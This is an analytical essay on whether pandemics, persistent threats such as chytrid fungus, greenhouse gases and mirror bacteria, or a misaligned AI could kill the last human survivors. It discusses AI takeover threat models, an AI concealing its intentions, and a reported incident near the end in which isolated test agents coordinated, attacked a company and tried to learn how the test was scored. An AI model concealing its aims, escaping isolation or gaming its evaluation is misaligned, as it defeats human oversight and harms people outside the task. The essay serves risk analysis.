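RAND's clearest example of a follow-up is a nuclear strike rather than a second pathogen. According to The Sociable, the report suggests that a pathogen might not need to stay more than 99% lethal if the attacker also launched nuclear weapons at "any surviving human population centers." At 99% lethality, at least 82 million people would survive. If they gathered in groups of 1,000, there would be 82,000 groups, or about seven for every nuclear warhead in the world. More importantly, the attacker would have to know which places still had people. A launch at targets chosen before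 the pandemic would hit many cities that were already empty and miss the places where the survivors had gone.

In theory, aimed attacks can finish quickly. If the 820,000 isolated people lived in 8,200 groups of 100, and each round of searching and attack destroyed half of the remaining groups, about one group would be left after thirteen rounds. If the attacks were instead repeated blindly and the survivors learned from them, well over half of the isolated people would still be alive after any number of rounds.

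Keeping up that rate would be much harder than the halving makes it look, because the last groups would be the hardest to find, as on Santiago, and would know that someone was hunting them.

The operator would also have to last. Suppose it had a 10% chance in each round of dying, breaking down, running out of supplies or giving up. Its chance of completing all thirteen rounds would be about 25%. At 20% per round, the chance would be about 5%. If each round destroyed half as many groups, the operator would need 32 rounds, and its chance of completing them would be about 3% even at the 10% risk.

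Human attackers would face that risk from the moment of the first release. They would have to protect themselves from their own disease and the collapse it caused, and would start out as one more isolated group with limited stores. If they killed everyone else, the species would not be extinct until they too had died. A group committed enough to want extinction might accept this, but its members would have to hold to the plan for years, after seeing what they had done, without a single defection.

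## Threats that stay in the environment: amphibian fungus, greenhouse gases and mirror bacteria

Human attackers who wanted to kill the last survivors would have to keep hunting for years in a world they had wrecked. A threat that stays dangerous by itself can reach survivors without anyone looking for them, because most people in a refuge eventually have to plant crops outside, fetch water or open the door.

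A persistent threat can work slowly. In the earlier model of isolated groups, a contact rate of only 1% a year would reduce 1,000 groups to one in about 690 years, provided that the groups did not multiply faster than the threat killed them. A persistent threat can therefore eliminate survivors without pursuing them only if they cannot avoid it for long or cannot increase their numbers while it lasts. A fungus has apparently wiped out dozens of frog species this way, but a cobalt bomb would probably leave human survivors because its debris would miss some places.

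### The chytrid fungus

*Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, usually called the chytrid fungus, infects the skin of amphibians. The skin peels, the animal becomes sluggish and stiff, and in susceptible species it soon dies. Biologists discovered the fungus in the late 1990s in protected rainforests in Australia and Panama.

In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in the journal *Science* that the chytrid fungus had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of which were presumed extinct. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports that researchers have found the fungus in 93 of the 134 countries where they have looked for it. They have tested 2,525 species and found at least one infected animal in 1,375 of them. The toll is terrible for one disease, but most of the species it infects still exist. Even if none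 of the 90 lost species is among those 1,375, only about 6% of the species known or presumed to have been infected have died out.

The figure of 90 is disputed. Years before the global count, Heard, Smith and Ripp (2011), in *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species*, found that researchers had confirmed illness from the fungus in only 14% of the species that the Red List, the main international register of endangered species, described as at risk from the disease. In 2020 Max Lambert and colleagues argued in *Science* that the count's data and methods were deficient and that nobody knew how many species the disease had affected. Scheele's team replied that its critics had taken too narrow a view of the evidence, and stood by its figures.

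The disagreement is hard to settle because, by the team's own account, the declines peaked in the 1980s, before anyone knew that the fungus existed. A standard of proof strict enough to exclude losses with other causes will also miss species that vanished without leaving samples. *Silent Springs*, a 2009 review, warned against exaggerating the role of the fungus when habitat loss was the main cause of amphibian decline. But habitat loss is a poor explanation for extinctions in forests that nobody had cut down, and *The Multifaceted Importance of Amphibians* (2026) attributes rapid declines and extinctions in intact, protected habitats to the fungus. The exact total may well be wrong, but the disease probably drove a good number of species to extinction.

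### How tolerant frogs keep the fungus going

The theory of disease-induced extinction predicts that a reservoir makes a species more likely to die out, and the chytrid fungus has many reservoirs. Some amphibians, including the American bullfrog, often carry it without becoming ill. In south-eastern Australia, the common eastern froglet can be heavily infected and remain abundant in the same wetlands where corroboree frogs die. Infected froglets release swimming spores into the water, so a corroboree frog can catch the disease even if it is the last of its kind in the marsh. In *Riders of a Modern-Day Ark*, Ross Alford of James Cook University says biologists suspected early on that the fungus also lived on things other than amphibians. Later research found it in crayfish.

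If the fungus depended on the rare species alone, infections would become less frequent as that species dwindled. But a tolerant species nearby can sustain the fungus, so the risk to each remaining member of the rare species stays roughly the same, even though nothing is hunting them. Suppose infection kills 20% of a population of 1,000 frogs every year, and births, minus all other deaths, then add 15% to the number left. The population shrinks by 8% a year, falling to about 15 frogs after 50 years and to one after 83.

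A small change can reverse the result. If the frogs evolve enough resistance to cut yearly deaths from infection to 10%, the same population grows by 3.5% a year even with the fungus still in the water, because births then outnumber deaths.

Something like this seems to have happened in parts of the Americas. Jamie Voyles and colleagues reported in 2018 that several Panamanian frog species had begun to recover, although samples of the fungus from before and after the recovery were equally dangerous. Skin secretions from the wild frogs inhibited the fungus better than secretions from captive frogs that had never been exposed to it. In Yosemite National Park, Roland Knapp and colleagues found that the number of Sierra Nevada yellow-legged frogs had risen about sevenfold in 20 years. Reduced susceptibility to the fungus was probably one cause. Another was that introduced fish disappeared from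 many of the park's lakes after people stopped stocking them.

Other frogs survived because of where they lived. Biologists thought the armoured mist frog of Queensland was extinct until 2008, when they found it in a dry, open forest away from the cool rainforest where it had vanished. The frogs there carried the fungus, but warm rocks may have helped them keep it in check. The fungus could not respond by trying another method, as a pursuer might have done.

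In the 2019 assessment, only 12% of the species that had declined showed any sign of recovery, and 39% were still declining. The fungus's ability to stay in the environment has evidently been enough to destroy species with few animals in a small area, where every pond had much the same conditions. Humans are a single species with an enormous range, so a comparable threat would have to make life impossible in all of it to wipe them out.

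### Gases that could heat the whole planet

RAND's third scenario comes closest to that. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move to cooler places, as far as the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. He says that a few hundred megatons of them would heat the Earth until it had "no environmental niche left for humanity." That is a few hundred million tonnes of gas, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year.

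Such an attack would not require searching for people, because the atmosphere mixes. A gas that lasts for centuries spreads around the globe within a few years, wherever it is released, so a forest village and an Antarctic base would both warm. The unexposed share in the survivor formula would therefore be close to zero from the start.

The gases would also outlast almost any store of food. If a gas lasted 500 years on average before breaking down, about 90% of it would remain after 50 years, compared with 0.14% of a cobalt bomb's radioactive cobalt. The largest food stocks in Beckstead's survey would last five years, and 99% of the gas would still be in the atmosphere when they ran out.

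Heat would not be equally severe everywhere, so whether it killed everyone would depend on conditions in the coolest places. The human body can't shed heat for long once air saturated with moisture reaches roughly 35 °C, and many people would die well below that. Vermeer's article gives the weight of gas but no temperature for the poles or the high mountains. If summers there stayed below the limit and food could still grow, some people could survive.

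An attacker using these gases would have to do all its work before the disaster, while billions of people were alive, watching and able to shut down factories. According to The Sociable, RAND lists three minimum requirements for an AI in this scenario. It would need to have human extinction as its objective, organize chemical manufacturing on a large scale, and conceal its intentions, its actions and their effects. Unlike a pursuer, which has to outlast its victims, the attacker would have to last only until enough of the gases were in the air.

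That would be hard to hide. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Releasing 300 million tonnes over ten years would mean 30 million tonnes a year, more than 2,000 times as much. Monitoring is not instant, though, since the scientists took several years to notice the smaller increase. An attacker could also make a gas and store it before releasing it, as in The Sociable's account, but would then have to hide the stores as well as the factories.

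People would have time to react even after the release, because the oceans absorb heat and delay the full warming by decades. They could reflect some sunlight by putting fine particles into the stratosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, so the defenders would have to keep replacing them for the centuries that the gases lasted, while the attacker would not have to keep anything going.

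Vermeer also writes that an AI would have to be able to run without people, because causing full extinction would take further action after society began to collapse. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the heat would leave nowhere to live, since there would then be no survivors to act against. The requirement makes more sense if the heating might fall somewhat short, or if some people might survive in artificially cooled shelters.

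Existential Risk Observatory, RAND's most direct critic, does not dispute the figures for the gases. It claims that RAND found extinction highly unlikely, but that describes RAND's finding on pathogens poorly and its finding on the gases even less well. It mainly objects that RAND never explains why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and that taking control of humanity requires far less than killing everyone. An AI that had control could make the gases openly, so it would no longer need concealment, which is probably the hardest of the three requirements. But most of the danger would then lie in how it gained control, and the gases would be only one of many ways it could kill people.

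### The warning about mirror bacteria

A living organism could persist without an enormous initial release because it would multiply. In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries, including Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many molecules in living things have a mirror image, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed.

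Researchers were once keen on creating mirror life. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that everybody at a 2019 workshop thought it was "cool". Supporters also expected it to be safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes a proposal that mirror organisms' own chemistry would contain them, since they would not interact with other life. The scientists who issued the 2024 warning drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Viruses, predators and immune systems control bacteria by interacting with them, so little might stop a bacterium they could not recognize. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the scientists had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until they worked on the accompanying 299-page analysis.

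They thought the first such organism was at least a decade away. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on meetings in Japan, gives a range of 10 to 30 years, while 80,000 Hours thinks it might take less than 10.

### Why they might spread, and why they might not

Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, argue that mirror bacteria would probably grow slowly because they couldn't digest much of the food in soil and water. But they could use some nutrients that have no handedness, and they would hardly be affected by viruses and microscopic grazers, the main causes of bacterial death.

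Suppose that ordinary bacteria in a pond divide once a day on average and die just as fast, so their numbers hold steady. Mirror bacteria, short of food, might divide only once every five days. If drying, cold and starvation killed 10% of them each day, their numbers would still double about every three weeks. If 30% died each day, they would die out. These rates are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones without the organism.

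Experiments with mirror molecules provide some indirect evidence. Cooper and Sweere report that a strand of mirror DNA was still detectable in pond water after a year, while ordinary DNA lasted a day. They add that a whole cell would also have to withstand drought and unsuitable temperatures, which affect mirror and ordinary cells alike. The common laboratory bacterium they use as a model grows only between 8 and 48 °C, so frozen ground would stop a mirror version from growing, though it might not kill it. If travellers, animals or ocean currents carried the bacteria to new places, most might fail to establish themselves, but any that did would be almost impossible to remove.

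The danger to people would come from infection through cuts and other gaps in the body's barriers. Immune cells recognize invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they would miss most signs of a mirror bacterium. It might then do harm just by growing, without the toxins that ordinary pathogens use. Cooper and Sweere compare this with two inherited immune disorders that kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment, and expect mirror bacteria to evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables. 80,000 Hours quotes one of the scientists behind the warning as saying, "Any exposure to contaminated dust or soil could be fatal."

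Even a death rate of 99% would leave 82 million people alive after one exposure, but they would still be living among the bacteria. If half of those left died each year, fewer than a hundred would remain after 20 years. A persistent infection could thus have the effect that Turchin and colleagues looked for in a series of separate pandemics, provided that survivors did not become immune and were all equally vulnerable. The frogs of Panama are a reason to doubt that everyone would be equally vulnerable. But mirror bacteria might also infect crops and livestock, so even people with some resistance could go hungry.

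### How scientists and governments responded

The National Academies discussed the warning at a workshop in September 2025, at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit set up to study the risk. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records wide disagreement. Karl Thompson said that significant evidence for judging the threat was missing. Nicholas Adams and Lynn Rothschild raised the problem of survivorship bias, since biologists know most about organisms that succeeded and the fossil record is full of ones that failed. Others asked whether predators would leave mirror cells alone, and how strongly immune systems would respond. Douglas Cameron pointed out that some substances cells produce are harmful in mirror form, so the natural world might be poisonous to mirror bacteria. Cooper and Sweere reply that the limited research so far has found this harm only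 at concentrations higher than those in nature.

The sceptics are right that no experiment has shown a mirror cell surviving outdoors. Some of the most confident statements also come from people close to the campaign against creating one; Sweere, for example, works for the fund that requested the workshop. But releasing a mirror cell to test this would be reckless, and most of the unanswered questions can be studied with mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. UNU's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology* summary calls the risks of such molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high".

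Policy has moved toward not building mirror bacteria. In October 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, with regulation to follow. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two philanthropic funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund such work. The law professor Alta Charo told the workshop that nobody could enforce the moratorium. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* says the scientists behind the warning believe no one is now trying to make mirror bacteria. However, Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* says some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell.

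In that strategy, published in July 2026, RAND urges the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers, because mirror bacteria created anywhere could endanger everyone. RAND's *Mirror Life* argues that prevention is the only reliable defence, because knowledge of how to reproduce the organism could spread quickly once it existed. On the day RAND released the strategy, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policies on the subject.

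### What survivors could still do

These threats leave people, or frogs, with different ways to survive.

| Threat | Places that might stay habitable | Sealed shelter | Treatment | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chytrid fungus | some warm or dry sites | works well in captivity | works in captivity, impractical in the wild | has probably evolved in some species |
| Potent greenhouse gases | none, if RAND is right | would need cooling, power and food for centuries | cooling the planet, with constant renewal | very unlikely |
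| Mirror bacteria | unknown, perhaps very cold or dry ones | might work if people could filter air and grow clean food | some existing antibiotics should work, with uncertain results | unknown |

Antibiotics usually work together with the immune system, Cooper and Sweere explain, so a drug that kills mirror bacteria in a dish might not clear an infection that the immune system cannot detect. People could disinfect a small area, but they would have to keep doing it because more bacteria would arrive from outside. Cooper and Sweere call controlling the bacteria across the wider environment "close to hopeless".

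Captive frogs get food, clean water and medicine from zookeepers who can walk outside. People in a shelter would have to supply all of that themselves and repair their own pumps and filters, and the longer the threat lasted, the more chances they would have to make a mistake. If each shelter had a 1% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others, about 950 of 1,000 would still work after five years. After 500 years, about seven would, even if nobody attacked them. To keep the number of shelters steady, the survivors would have to build about ten new ones a year for every thousand in use, in air that was too hot or among bacteria that could kill them.

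## A misaligned AI that outlasts or displaces its survivors

Writers who think AI could reach the last survivors usually make one of three claims, and some switch between them within a paragraph. The AI might search for survivors, as Murphy imagined, which would be adaptive pursuit. It might take control of the world first and then have as long as it needed, in which case its advantage is duration tolerance. Or it might kill people without ever looking for them, by using land, energy and air for its own projects.

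"Displacement" is a fair name for that last idea. It resembles persistence, because conditions become deadly for everyone whether or not anyone is targeting them. But the AI would be running its industry the whole time, and that industry could grow, whereas fallout fades.

All three claims concern an AI that its developers no longer control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes a separate path to catastrophe in which people use AI as a weapon. Those people would still have the same problems with food, age and loyalty as other human attackers.

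### What RAND thinks an AI would need

In Scientific American, Vermeer writes that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: extinction as an objective, control of key physical systems such as chemical plants, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. His team concluded that an AI missing any of the four would fail. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

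The team drew up this list for nuclear war, pathogens and greenhouse gases. The three claims about AI rely on it to different degrees.

| RAND's requirement | Searching on purpose | Taking control first | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction as an objective | needed, or some other goal that requires killing everyone | not needed to take control, though something must later cause the deaths | not needed |
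| Control of physical systems | needed | needed | needed on the largest scale |
| Persuasion and concealment | needed while people could still stop it | needed until control is secure | needed until control is secure, unless people welcome the changes |
| Operation without human upkeep | needed once the workforce is dead or in hiding | not needed while people still work for it | needed before the last people die |

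People disagree about whether an AI would have to aim at human extinction to cause it. RAND's report, as quoted by The Sociable, says extinction would not be plausible in its three scenarios unless an actor intentionally sought it. People who expect AI to displace humans think indifference would be enough. Displacement was not one of RAND's scenarios, so its statement doesn't refute them, but they still have to show how an AI with no interest in survivors would reach the most remote ones.

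The need for upkeep is a stronger objection to this scenario. An AI that killed the people who repair power lines before it could replace them would lose its own power supply. How much this matters depends on what the AI is trying to do. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year and it could not make new ones, about 4% would still work after 30 years. Those might be enough to direct a search for survivors if the electricity stayed on, but they could not support an expanding industry.

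### Whether an AI would go looking for people

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the earlier pandemic estimates, also covered AI. Its superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) gave a median chance of 2.13% that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. They gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left. The AI experts gave 12% and 3% for the same two outcomes.

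The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, almost twice that of an AI catastrophe, but thought nuclear weapons were roughly a tenth as likely as AI to cause extinction. Dividing the median extinction forecasts by the median catastrophe forecasts implies, crudely, that they expected about one in a hundred nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction and nearly one in five AI catastrophes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that AI ranked as the most likely cause of extinction "maybe because it can deliberately hunt down survivors".

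That is a guess about the forecasters' thinking, and their teams' written summaries only partly support it. Several teams argued instead that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely hard even for a very capable AI. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples alone number about ten thousand. Others doubted that an AI would bother, because one trying to avoid being switched off would have little to fear from a jungle village, just as people see no need to exterminate every raccoon. Forecasters who put the risk higher replied that an AI might develop technologies nobody has thought of, or destroy something that everyone depends on.

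These opinions are old. The forecasters stopped updating their answers in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and some participants later complained that others in their groups had put in little effort. But the question about motive is still relevant. The hunters on Santiago spent heavily to kill the last goats because one pregnant female could undo their work, and an AI would need a comparable reason to pursue the last human survivors.

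Nate Soares, who has argued for years that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, gives one reason in *But why would the AI kill us?*. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival to the first. He thinks getting rid of them would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop every attempt, especially since they would try to evade surveillance.

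This is a good reason to kill or disarm people who have laboratories and data centres, but a much weaker reason to search a forest for survivors. Three thousand survivors whose numbers grew by 2% a year would take about 750 years to reach today's population, and they would have to rebuild an industrial economy before they could make a computer chip, so an AI could check on them once a decade. A commenter on Soares's post argued that even several AI guards for every living person would use few resources compared with feeding the people, and far less than a trillionth of what such an AI would own.

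It is hard to see why an AI would hunt down harmless groups unless it wanted people dead as an end in itself, or was still too weak to feel safe. An AI that weak might well kill people who could threaten it. But it would also have the least capacity to spare for searching islands, and people with armies would still be trying to destroy it. The tournament's sceptics made this point too, noting that several countries have forces spread around the world and under the sea.

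### Taking control first

Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND that taking control requires far less than killing everyone, and based this argument on how conquerors behave. Its example was the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI might similarly gain control by showing that resistance was hopeless, or by manipulating people's beliefs so that they never resisted. It could then cause extinction, if that were its goal, by any means and over any length of time.

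If control makes extinction much easier, it belongs in a study of whether extinction is possible. So it seems unfair to object, as one reader did, that the reply changes the question because RAND had deliberately limited itself to extinction. In terms of RAND's list, an AI in control would no longer have to hide or persuade anyone. It could keep human technicians at work for as long as it needed them and build their replacements openly.

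The Dutch example shows that an attacker can win control of a country while killing very few of its people, but it is weaker evidence for the second half of the argument. The Dutch army had already been fighting for days and was losing, the government carried on from London, and Allied armies ended the occupation five years later. If an AI controlled the whole world, no outside army would be left to end its control. But that control would have to be far more complete than any conqueror's, and the Rotterdam comparison doesn't show how hard that would be to achieve.

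Even with unlimited time, an AI in control still has to search for survivors, make the world uninhabitable, or do something else that kills people. If isolated groups multiply faster than the AI finds them, waiting only leaves more of them. But control removes the deadline. A gang that has to find everyone before its fuel runs out will probably fail, while an AI that could maintain itself might search one region at a time for centuries.

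The reply leaves out another danger of a long period of control, which is that people at the mercy of an AI survive only as long as it keeps sparing them. Suppose the AI has no wish to kill them now, but there is a 1% chance each year that it adopts a policy of killing them. Their chance of lasting 300 years is then about 5%, or about 74% if the annual chance is 0.1%. The same arithmetic applies to the AI's hold on power. If it also had a 1% chance each year of losing control, it would be as likely to lose control first as to adopt that policy first.

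Forecasters' answers depend on how far ahead they look. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters estimated the chance of human extinction, assuming that AI able to replace human labour, or to transform the economy as much, arrives by 2070. Their median estimate was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The AI experts' figure rose only from 6% to 7%, perhaps because most of those who expected extinction expected it soon.

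A later project brought together people who disagreed about the danger to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups were closer on whether AI would eventually do great harm when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, such as a large fall in population. One of the main remaining disagreements was whether killing everyone, including the last survivors, would still be difficult for an advanced AI.

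### Survivors with nowhere left to live

*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an answer on the educational website AISafety.info, accepts much of the forecasters' case, including that people in remote places might survive a nuclear or biological attack and that an AI might see no need to pursue them. But those people would still be exposed to the side effects of whatever the AI did next. An AI with uncontested control could expand its industry much faster than human economies have grown, and might cover the Earth's surface with factories and power plants, capture the Sun's energy or take the planet apart for materials.

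Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky consider this the most likely result of building AI that is smarter than people. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the AI would consume the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own and treats human survival as a niche possibility. The book also tells a story about an imaginary AI called Sable. In The Spectator's summary, crops fail as solar cells darken the sky, small fusion generators copy themselves every hour and the oceans boil.

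The physics of waste heat shows how an industry could kill people it had never located. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. The planet sheds heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so in the simplest model:

warming in °C = 255 × [(1 + W/S)^(1/4) − 1]

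W is the waste heat, S is the absorbed sunlight and 255 is the temperature, in kelvins, at which the Earth radiates to space.

| Doublings of energy use | Warming from waste heat | Time if use doubles every year | Time if use grows 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.3 °C | 7 years | 245 years |
| 10 | 10 °C | 10 years | 350 years |
| 12 | 35 °C | 12 years | 420 years |
| 14 | 98 °C | 14 years | 490 years |

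This applies to nuclear power and to sunlight collected in space and sent to Earth. Solar panels on the ground add little heat, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the Earth anyway. The model leaves out water vapour and other feedbacks, which would probably increase the warming.

For the first seven doublings, the heat would warm the planet no more than people already have. Five doublings later, only polar regions and high mountains might be cool enough to live in, and after two more, those would be too hot as well. If the heat doubled every year, survivors would have a few years between the first serious discomfort and the loss of the last habitable places. Like the greenhouse gases RAND considered, the heat would reach almost everyone.

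Taking land is much less thorough. If hunter-gatherers need ten square kilometres each, and an AI covered 99% of the world's land with machinery, the remaining 1% could in principle support about 149,000 people. The AI would have to cover 99.9993% to leave room for fewer than a hundred. In practice the uncovered land would support fewer people, since it might be desert or scattered in useless pieces. But an AI that takes only the best land for its industry will leave people on the rest, as farmers did for thousands of years.

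That weakens one of the more detailed published scenarios. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how people might die without anyone intending it. Robots take over nearly all work, then become most of the world's consumers and voters. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, so region after region gives up farming. Pollution rises because machines can tolerate it. People protest, the machines kill some of the violent protesters, treating them as pests, and most of the remaining people starve within a few years.

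This is a believable way for billions of people to die. It requires no plot or concealment, because everyone regards the early stages as progress. But Critch and Tsimerman define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, which leaves open whether the last survivors would die too. A community that catches its own fish doesn't starve when the price of wheat rises. The machine economy would also have to ruin the sea or the climate to kill that community, and the mention of pollution only hints at this.

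People have displaced many species, mostly without trying to. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff uses that record as one of several rough guides to what happens to existing species when a more capable one arrives. The measures he collected of the share of species that go extinct after such an arrival range from zero to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.69%. The highest figures draw on the large animals that went extinct soon after people arrived. Across all his comparisons, his average for the share of human resources that advanced AI would control by about 2070 is 16–26%, far above his average for the chance of human extinction, 0.03–4%.

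He calls the exercise rough and warns that biological extinctions may have different causes from those AI would bring about. Still, the comparison suggests that a newcomer can take over a great deal without wiping out everything else. Widespread animals that eat almost anything, such as rats, have coped well with human expansion, and people are more widespread and adaptable than rats. But human industry has so far left the air breathable and the oceans liquid because people need them too, and an AI would not need either.

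Some tournament forecasters asked why an AI would stay on Earth when most of the solar system's matter and energy is elsewhere. Soares answers that an indifferent AI could use both Earth and the rest of the solar system, and that capturing most of the Sun's light would freeze the Earth even if no machine touched the planet. He adds that burning the living things on a square metre of ground would yield about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there, though he says he hadn't checked the figure in years.

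He is about right, according to a rough calculation from the carbon in the world's land plants. But that makes the whole biosphere a one-time gain worth about ten days of sunshine. An AI that cared nothing for people would still take it, but one with even a slight reason to leave it alone would lose almost nothing by doing so.

### How much caring would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument in reply to Soares's post. He estimated that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and humanity spends more than that on many things most people care about only slightly, such as protecting species they will never see. If an AI similarly had many weak preferences, a slight preference for keeping people alive could be enough for it to spare them. Christiano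 put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%.

Ryan Greenblatt works through the same idea in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. An AI that expected to use its resources evenly over more than 83 million years would lose less than a billionth of them by waiting a month. An impatient AI that valued everything 1% less for each year of delay would lose about one part in 1,200 of that value by waiting a month, more than 800,000 times as large a share.

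He guesses an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and roughly a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. The AI might be impatient, be competing with other AIs, or never get round to something so unimportant to it. After some adjustments, he estimates these chances of extinction within 300 years of a takeover.

| Cause of extinction | Chance, given a takeover |
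|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| Killing people to gain or keep power | 5%, if expansion has not already killed everyone |
| An active wish to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 4% |
| All causes, rounded | about 25% |

He expects about half of all people to die on average. These figures are guesses, and Redwood Research's page describes them as low-effort notes. In his estimate, most of the extinction risk comes from displacement, and about a sixth comes from an AI that wants people dead. The scenario that made AI seem so much worse than a pandemic, a machine hunting down the last survivors, contributes very little to the total.

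The total depends heavily on the first guess. A commenter on the notes put the chance of even slight caring no higher than 10–15%. Using 12.5% and keeping Greenblatt's other proportions raises the estimated risk from industrial expansion from 15% to nearly 50%.

Soares has a different objection. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something resembling people, but expects it to satisfy that interest with a version it likes better than the originals. He gives the example of horses, whose numbers collapsed when the car made them less useful and which survive because some people enjoy having them around. He accepts that an AI that cared about people in the same way would spare them, but thinks nobody yet knows how to build one.

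Even so, horses are nowhere near extinct. A preference too weak to save billions of people might still save a few thousand, which could be enough for the species to survive. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might let the oceans boil and still keep people in a shelter. Those people would be alive but have no control over their future, which many writers consider almost as bad as extinction.

A bargain might also protect people. Greenblatt thinks an impatient AI would be more willing to make a deal before it tried to take over, when people still had something to offer. They would have little to offer afterwards, and Soares argues that an AI that could rearrange matter well enough would turn people into something more useful than trading partners. Both discuss the possibility that distant aliens might give an AI something in return for keeping humans alive. This argument is hard to assess, and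 Soares chose not to go into it when commenters raised it.

Christiano worried most about competition. If several powerful AIs were fighting, one that stopped to protect the climate might lose, even if all of them would have preferred to protect it. This is the most convincing way for a small amount of caring to fail, because it could happen even if none of the AIs were wholly indifferent. But it would happen only if no AI won quickly and they couldn't agree on a limit, and Soares does not expect long fights over resources.

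### The complaint that nobody can test this

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that critics of their work at the AI company Mechanize have no standard argument for them to answer. The complaint is fair, though they have a commercial reason to dislike the critics' conclusion. If someone explains why an AI could not find people on an island, anyone who believes it could can always reply that a smarter one would find a way. Taken far enough, that reply becomes true by definition, because "smart enough" comes to mean "able to do it".

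Existential Risk Observatory concedes that its own account of an AI takeover is speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it. It also criticizes RAND for trying to predict what a mind far more intelligent than the researchers would do, but the same criticism applies to the prediction that such a mind would search every valley and kill the remaining survivors.

A claim that is hard to test may still be true, and waiting for proof would be foolish if the proof were everyone's death. Some parts of the claim are easier to check than others. We can calculate how much waste heat would make the planet unlivable, and engineers can find out how long machines run without repair crews. It is much harder to study whether an AI that doesn't yet exist would care slightly about people, and the estimates differ most on that question.

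### What the AI systems of 2026 can do

The non-profit METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure beyond 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months.

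At that rate it would reach 30 years of full-time human work, or about 60,000 hours, in around four years. That would not mean an AI could operate by itself for 30 years, because the hours measure how long a task would take a person. A model may finish a 16-hour task much faster than a person, and it fails half the time. METR's tasks also run on computers that people power, cool and repair.

METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during a security test, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Their apparent aim was to learn how the test was scored. The incident is relevant to RAND's requirements because it shows that many copies of an AI can work together without being asked, and that they can do harm while pursuing a goal unrelated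 to harming people. But the attack lasted about three days and depended on equipment that people maintained.

The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 study, *RepliBench*, tested some of the skills an AI would need to copy itself to other computers. The best model managed many of the separate steps but struggled to keep copies running reliably. Models have improved so much since then that this result may no longer hold. Even an AI that copied itself perfectly would still need existing machines to run on. Copies would protect it against the loss of one data centre, but they would all stop working if the electricity failed everywhere.

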